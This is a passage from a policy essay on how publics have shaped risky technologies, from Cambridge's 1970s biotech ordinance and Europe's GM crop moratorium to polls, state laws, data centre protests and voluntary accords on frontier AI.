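Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried towns without rules. In neighbouring Somerville, 200 residents came to a meeting about its proposed laboratory, and the city considered banning the research. The company moved on to Boston, where residents also protested and the city wrote new regulations. It settled in Cambridge in 1982. A company that has to borrow money for a building may worry less about strict rules than about having no rules and angry neighbours.

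*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also argues that the strict ordinance helped anchor the industry in Cambridge. About 130 companies now hold permits there, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of them under any tolerable rules, so that number alone is weak evidence. The two companies' searches are better evidence because their managers compared Cambridge with nearby towns. But we can't infer from two companies what the average company would have done, and biotechnology in California grew quickly under looser rules.

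Cambridge's residents changed how scientists worked in their city and who supervised them. They didn't slow the technology worldwide, and apart from the ban on the most dangerous experiments, they hadn't tried to. The companies stayed because the rules still allowed the work they had come to do.

### Europe's refusal of modified crops

European opponents of genetically modified crops wanted to keep them out, whatever the conditions. The European Union stopped approving new ones in October 1998. In June 1999, ministers from several member states agreed to block all applications until stricter rules on safety, labelling and traceability were ready. They passed no law, so people called the halt a de facto moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a variety of sweetcorn for import.

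The public didn't object to biotechnology in general. In a 2002 EU survey, 44% expected biotechnology to improve their lives and 17% did not, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. People strongly supported medical uses but not agricultural ones. Food scandals in the 1990s, especially mad cow disease, had also made many Europeans distrust officials who told them their food was safe.

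Opponents largely kept modified crops off European farms. Spain grew 20,000 to 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize, about 4–5% of its maize, using a variety the EU had approved before the moratorium. The seed company, Syngenta, voluntarily limited supplies until the moratorium ended. According to Menrad's *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology* (2004), no other member state grew modified crops commercially. Worldwide, farmers planted 58.7 million hectares of modified crops in 2002, more than twice as much as in 1998.

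European farmers still fed their animals soya from the Americas, much of it from a modified variety that the EU had approved in 1996. Shoppers in a country that grew no modified soya could therefore buy pork from pigs raised on it. But American maize exports to the EU almost disappeared, because American farmers had begun to plant varieties that the EU hadn't approved and mixed them with approved ones after harvest. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

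### Where the crop research went

Before a company can sell a modified crop in Europe, it has to test the crop in fields and notify the authorities of each trial. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) found that notifications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. The number of trials in the United States did not fall comparably, and trials became more common in many countries in Asia, Africa and South America.

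A survey for the European Commission asked institutions whether they had cancelled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years. Menrad gives the results:

| Institution | Answers | Had cancelled projects |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 33 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 21.6% |

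Companies were more than twice as likely as universities to cancel, presumably because a company needs a product it can sell. The respondents' reasons included unclear regulation and a lack of willing customers, each chosen by only 16–21% of them. Lifting the moratorium would have removed only some of the reasons for cancelling.

Some of the decline had other causes. Trials of crops with altered nutrients or industrial uses became rarer in the United States too, which suggests that such crops were hard to develop or sell anywhere. Plant biotechnology was also already declining relative to other biotechnology in European scientific journals between 1995 and 2000, mostly before the moratorium could have had much effect.

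Menrad predicted that companies would move their research out of the EU if the moratorium continued, NZ Herald reported. At least one large company eventually did. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina because too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. It also stopped developing crops solely for the European market. Although the moratorium had ended eight years earlier, Europe still grew hardly any modified crops.

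BASF's move to follow its customers is a clearer case of displacement than a rise in foreign trials, because American and Chinese researchers would have tested many of their crops whatever Europe did. When a company moves its headquarters and gives European opposition as the reason, that explanation is probably most of the evidence we need that the opposition caused the move.

European consumers also influenced farmers elsewhere. During a famine in 2002, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid. Its government cited health risks, but it also worried that modified seed would spread into local fields and endanger exports to Europe. This influence depended on Europe's importance as a customer, and it harmed people who had no vote in Europe.

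The EU has relaxed its rules for some newer genetic techniques. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 431–201 for a regulation on plants with targeted genetic changes, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that regulators will treat a plant like a conventional one once they have verified that it has only a few changes, which conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old rules, as do those engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. Member states can still ban the cultivation of these plants.

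The regulation applies to both imports and European crops, but only from July 2028, according to the European Commission. Europe's public therefore kept most modified crops out of European fields for almost three decades. This did not stop the technology from spreading, and European companies did less of the research.

### What people want from AI rules

Polls suggest that many people would accept slower progress in AI. Gallup, the Pew Research Center and YouGov have all asked about regulation. So has the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence.

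| Poll | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Over 3,000 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 American adults | Is the greater worry that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
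| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov, January 2025 | Over 2,300 British adults | Should it be illegal to develop AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |

The Gallup result is the most useful because the question mentions a drawback. YouGov ran its poll for ControlAI, which also campaigns against superintelligence, and campaigners ask questions that they expect to produce answers supporting their cause. None of the questions mentions China. Someone who accepts slower American progress might change their mind on hearing that Chinese companies would not slow down, so the polls don't show how many people would support the United States holding back alone.

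People can also agree with a pollster without giving anything up. A voter may want strict AI rules and still choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion, and politicians know this. Majorities of this size are therefore better evidence that people would tolerate strict rules than that they will demand them.

### State laws

All three frontier companies have their headquarters in California, so Californian voters can influence frontier AI more directly than almost anyone else. If the legislature refuses to act, voters can pass a law by ballot initiative, as they did to fund stem cell research. But SB 53, the disclosure law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025, does not limit what the companies may build.

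New York's RAISE Act is similar. The legislature's version would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that removed this ban. The changes also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which was about five minutes of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in late summer 2026.

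These laws may still make development safer. Employees and journalists can hold a company to a published policy, and the government can learn from incident reports about dangers it might otherwise miss. But neither law is likely to slow AI noticeably, though four out of five Americans told Gallup they would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

Congress has done more about harms that people can easily picture. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The victims were easy to identify, and no developer had to slow down its research.

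The federal government has also tried to stop states from going further. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to prevent states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the officials considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a legislature that expects a lawsuit may pass a weaker law.

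There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of fifty, and they couldn't escape it by moving to Texas. A national law could also change frontier development more than any state law, since the federal government controls chip exports and can negotiate with China. But a federal ban on state laws, with nothing to replace them, would leave Americans with less influence than they have now.

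The industry has spent heavily to shape these decisions. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026.

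It is hard to tell how many votes such money changes. The money may have more effect on other legislators, who can see what might happen to them if they sponsor a similar bill. Voters who want strict rules also have some wealthy backers, but they then depend on one AI company's money to regulate the others.

### Data centres

Local residents have had their clearest victories against data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in about three months of 2025, though most were only delayed.

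In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre that would have used city water for cooling. Tucson's residents protected their water supply this way, but they didn't stop the data centre. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and switched to a design that needed much less water.

In Memphis, residents fought xAI over the pollution from its gas turbines. When the company needed more power for its next data centre, it put turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. It may have chosen the site for its disused power station rather than because of the protests. Either way, pollution from the turbines can still reach people who live near the border on the Memphis side.

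A state can make such moves harder by acting for all its towns at once. In August 2026, Texas, which had attracted some of the largest projects, adopted a pause on data centres, with exemptions. A pause that exempts the sites where companies train their best models may protect some residents without affecting those models. If it covers those sites, the companies will first look for space in other states or abroad.

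Chips are easy to ship, so refusing one data centre usually changes where it is built and perhaps when it opens. Hundreds of refusals could slow frontier AI if they made electricity and land scarce across the country. Even then, American companies might build more in places such as Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners have already planned a large site. The American government would then have less control over the chips than if they were in the United States.

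People also oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to the danger of AI, such as noise, water use and electricity bills. A company may satisfy these opponents completely by paying for its own power station and planting some trees. Campaigners who hope to slow AI by blocking data centres are therefore relying on allies who may drop their opposition once their complaints are addressed.

### Employees and voluntary promises

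AI company employees are a much smaller group than the general public, but they have more direct power over development. In 2026, employees of several leading laboratories called for slower progress in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter is not binding, so its influence depends on what a company thinks its employees will do if it ignores them.

Employees at AI companies could have a lot of influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. But they were defending their chief executive and, in many cases, valuable shares, whereas employees who demand a slowdown put their shares at risk.

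Employees have also stopped a company from doing work they considered dangerous. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

Employees at all three frontier companies would need to act together to avoid the same result, and even then Chinese developers would continue. Employees may be more likely to succeed with smaller demands. For example, a company might agree to let outside inspectors see its internal models, because this is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

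On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they made to President Biden. Based on what the companies had made public, the average score was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, though a company might reasonably keep such measures secret.

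The accord covers every frontier company, which neither a state law nor a single group of employees could ensure. It might make development safer if the auditors are independent and publish their findings. It is unlikely to slow frontier development, because a company that dislikes an auditor's conclusion can continue anyway, and voters have no say in that decision.

### What Britain could achieve with strict rules

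Britain is unusual among countries without a frontier company of their own because Google DeepMind does much of its research in London. But DeepMind's parent company is American and could move that research. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's large market and China's economic weight.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. In September 2026, the government's published AI plans still contained no bill to introduce these rules. Ritchie and colleagues think one possible reason is fear of losing investment, especially from American companies that can easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, pointed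 out that some of these companies spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and recommended "a sense of humility".

Suppose Britain banned the development of AI smarter than humans, as most respondents to YouGov's poll wanted. The ban would apply to Google DeepMind's researchers in London. Google could end the research or move it to California, and it would probably move it to avoid falling behind the other two frontier companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google might lose time because some researchers would refuse to emigrate, but the ban wouldn't slow its two competitors.

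Britain could instead regulate what companies sell there, as the EU does. Companies would probably accept safety tests they had already run for the EU, but if the tests were much stricter, they might withhold new models from British customers. Neither kind of test would protect British residents from an accident in an American laboratory.

Clear rules might also frighten investors less than ministers expect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that delaying regulation is also risky, because companies don't know which rules they will eventually face. Biotechnology companies had complained of the same uncertainty in Boston's suburbs. The comparison has limits, since Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it isn't obvious that an American AI company needs to be in London.

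Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator that applies general principles to the most advanced AI development. This might make development in London safer without giving Google a strong reason to leave. Stricter rules would do more only if other countries adopted them too.

So far, Britain has had more influence as a host and tester than as a regulator. At the summit it organised at Bletchley Park in 2023, China and the United States signed the same declaration on AI risks. At the next summit, which Britain co-chaired in Seoul, leading American companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu promised to write safety frameworks. Britain also founded the first government institute for testing frontier models, with £100 million of public money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the institute for working as quickly as a start-up.

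The institute can find dangers that a company has missed, and the company may fix them for customers everywhere. But companies give it access voluntarily, and a company is most likely to refuse when it has something to hide. A law requiring access to any model sold in Britain would make this influence more reliable and place little burden on the companies.

The public in a country without AI developers can sometimes influence AI development through the chip supply chain. Dutch voters elect the government that licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korean voters elect the one that oversees two of the three main memory producers. A strict domestic AI law in the Netherlands would barely affect the most advanced AI, but a decision about ASML could slow every developer that needs new chips. Most countries have no such company. Their citizens can protect themselves from some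 products and support an international agreement, but they can do little else to influence what the leading developers build.

### Arguments against more public control

The public may misunderstand frontier AI, but many experts also want more regulation. Critics doubt that ordinary people know enough to judge the technology. Most voters have never read a safety evaluation, and their opinions may come from films or one bad experience with a chatbot. But the same Pew study also surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts, and 56% of them worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, almost the same share as among the public.

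The Cambridge case also suggests that people without expertise can reach sensible decisions if they have enough time. The board studied one specific question for four months with help from experts, and its rules were workable. People answering a telephone poll have neither that time nor that help. For AI, a similar board might decide whether a company's safety evidence is good enough for the next training run, though it would need confidential information that companies would be very reluctant to share.

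A cautious public may also refuse things that would have helped it. If Vellucci had won, Cambridge would have banned a technology that soon produced insulin and has caused no known public health disaster. In 2016, the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no evidence that food from genetically modified crops was less safe than other food. European farmers went without useful crops because of a feared danger that seems not to have existed, at least for consumers. If AI can find new drugs, every year of unnecessary delay will also mean deaths that those drugs could have prevented.

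This objection is serious, but people only know that these technologies were safe because scientists spent years testing and using them. Europeans could also reverse their decision, and in 2026 they partly did. If a company builds an AI system it can't control, that may be impossible to reverse. When the danger is permanent and caution would only delay the benefits, the public does less harm by being too cautious than by not being cautious enough.

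If every town is free to refuse a data centre, the country may end up with too few of them, just as many cities have too few homes. A town near a data centre has to live with the noise and the power lines, while people all over the world use the AI, so each town can have good reasons to refuse. The usual remedy is to let a state or national government overrule the town, or to pay the town enough that it agrees.

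Payment can be effective at winning local support, sometimes so effective that local people can't be relied on to restrain a dangerous technology. Before the 1982 vote on Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would attack the company at the hearing but wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes. A year later, he attended the ribbon-cutting at Biogen's new plant and joked that the company's treasurer was already on his way to the city offices with the tax payments.
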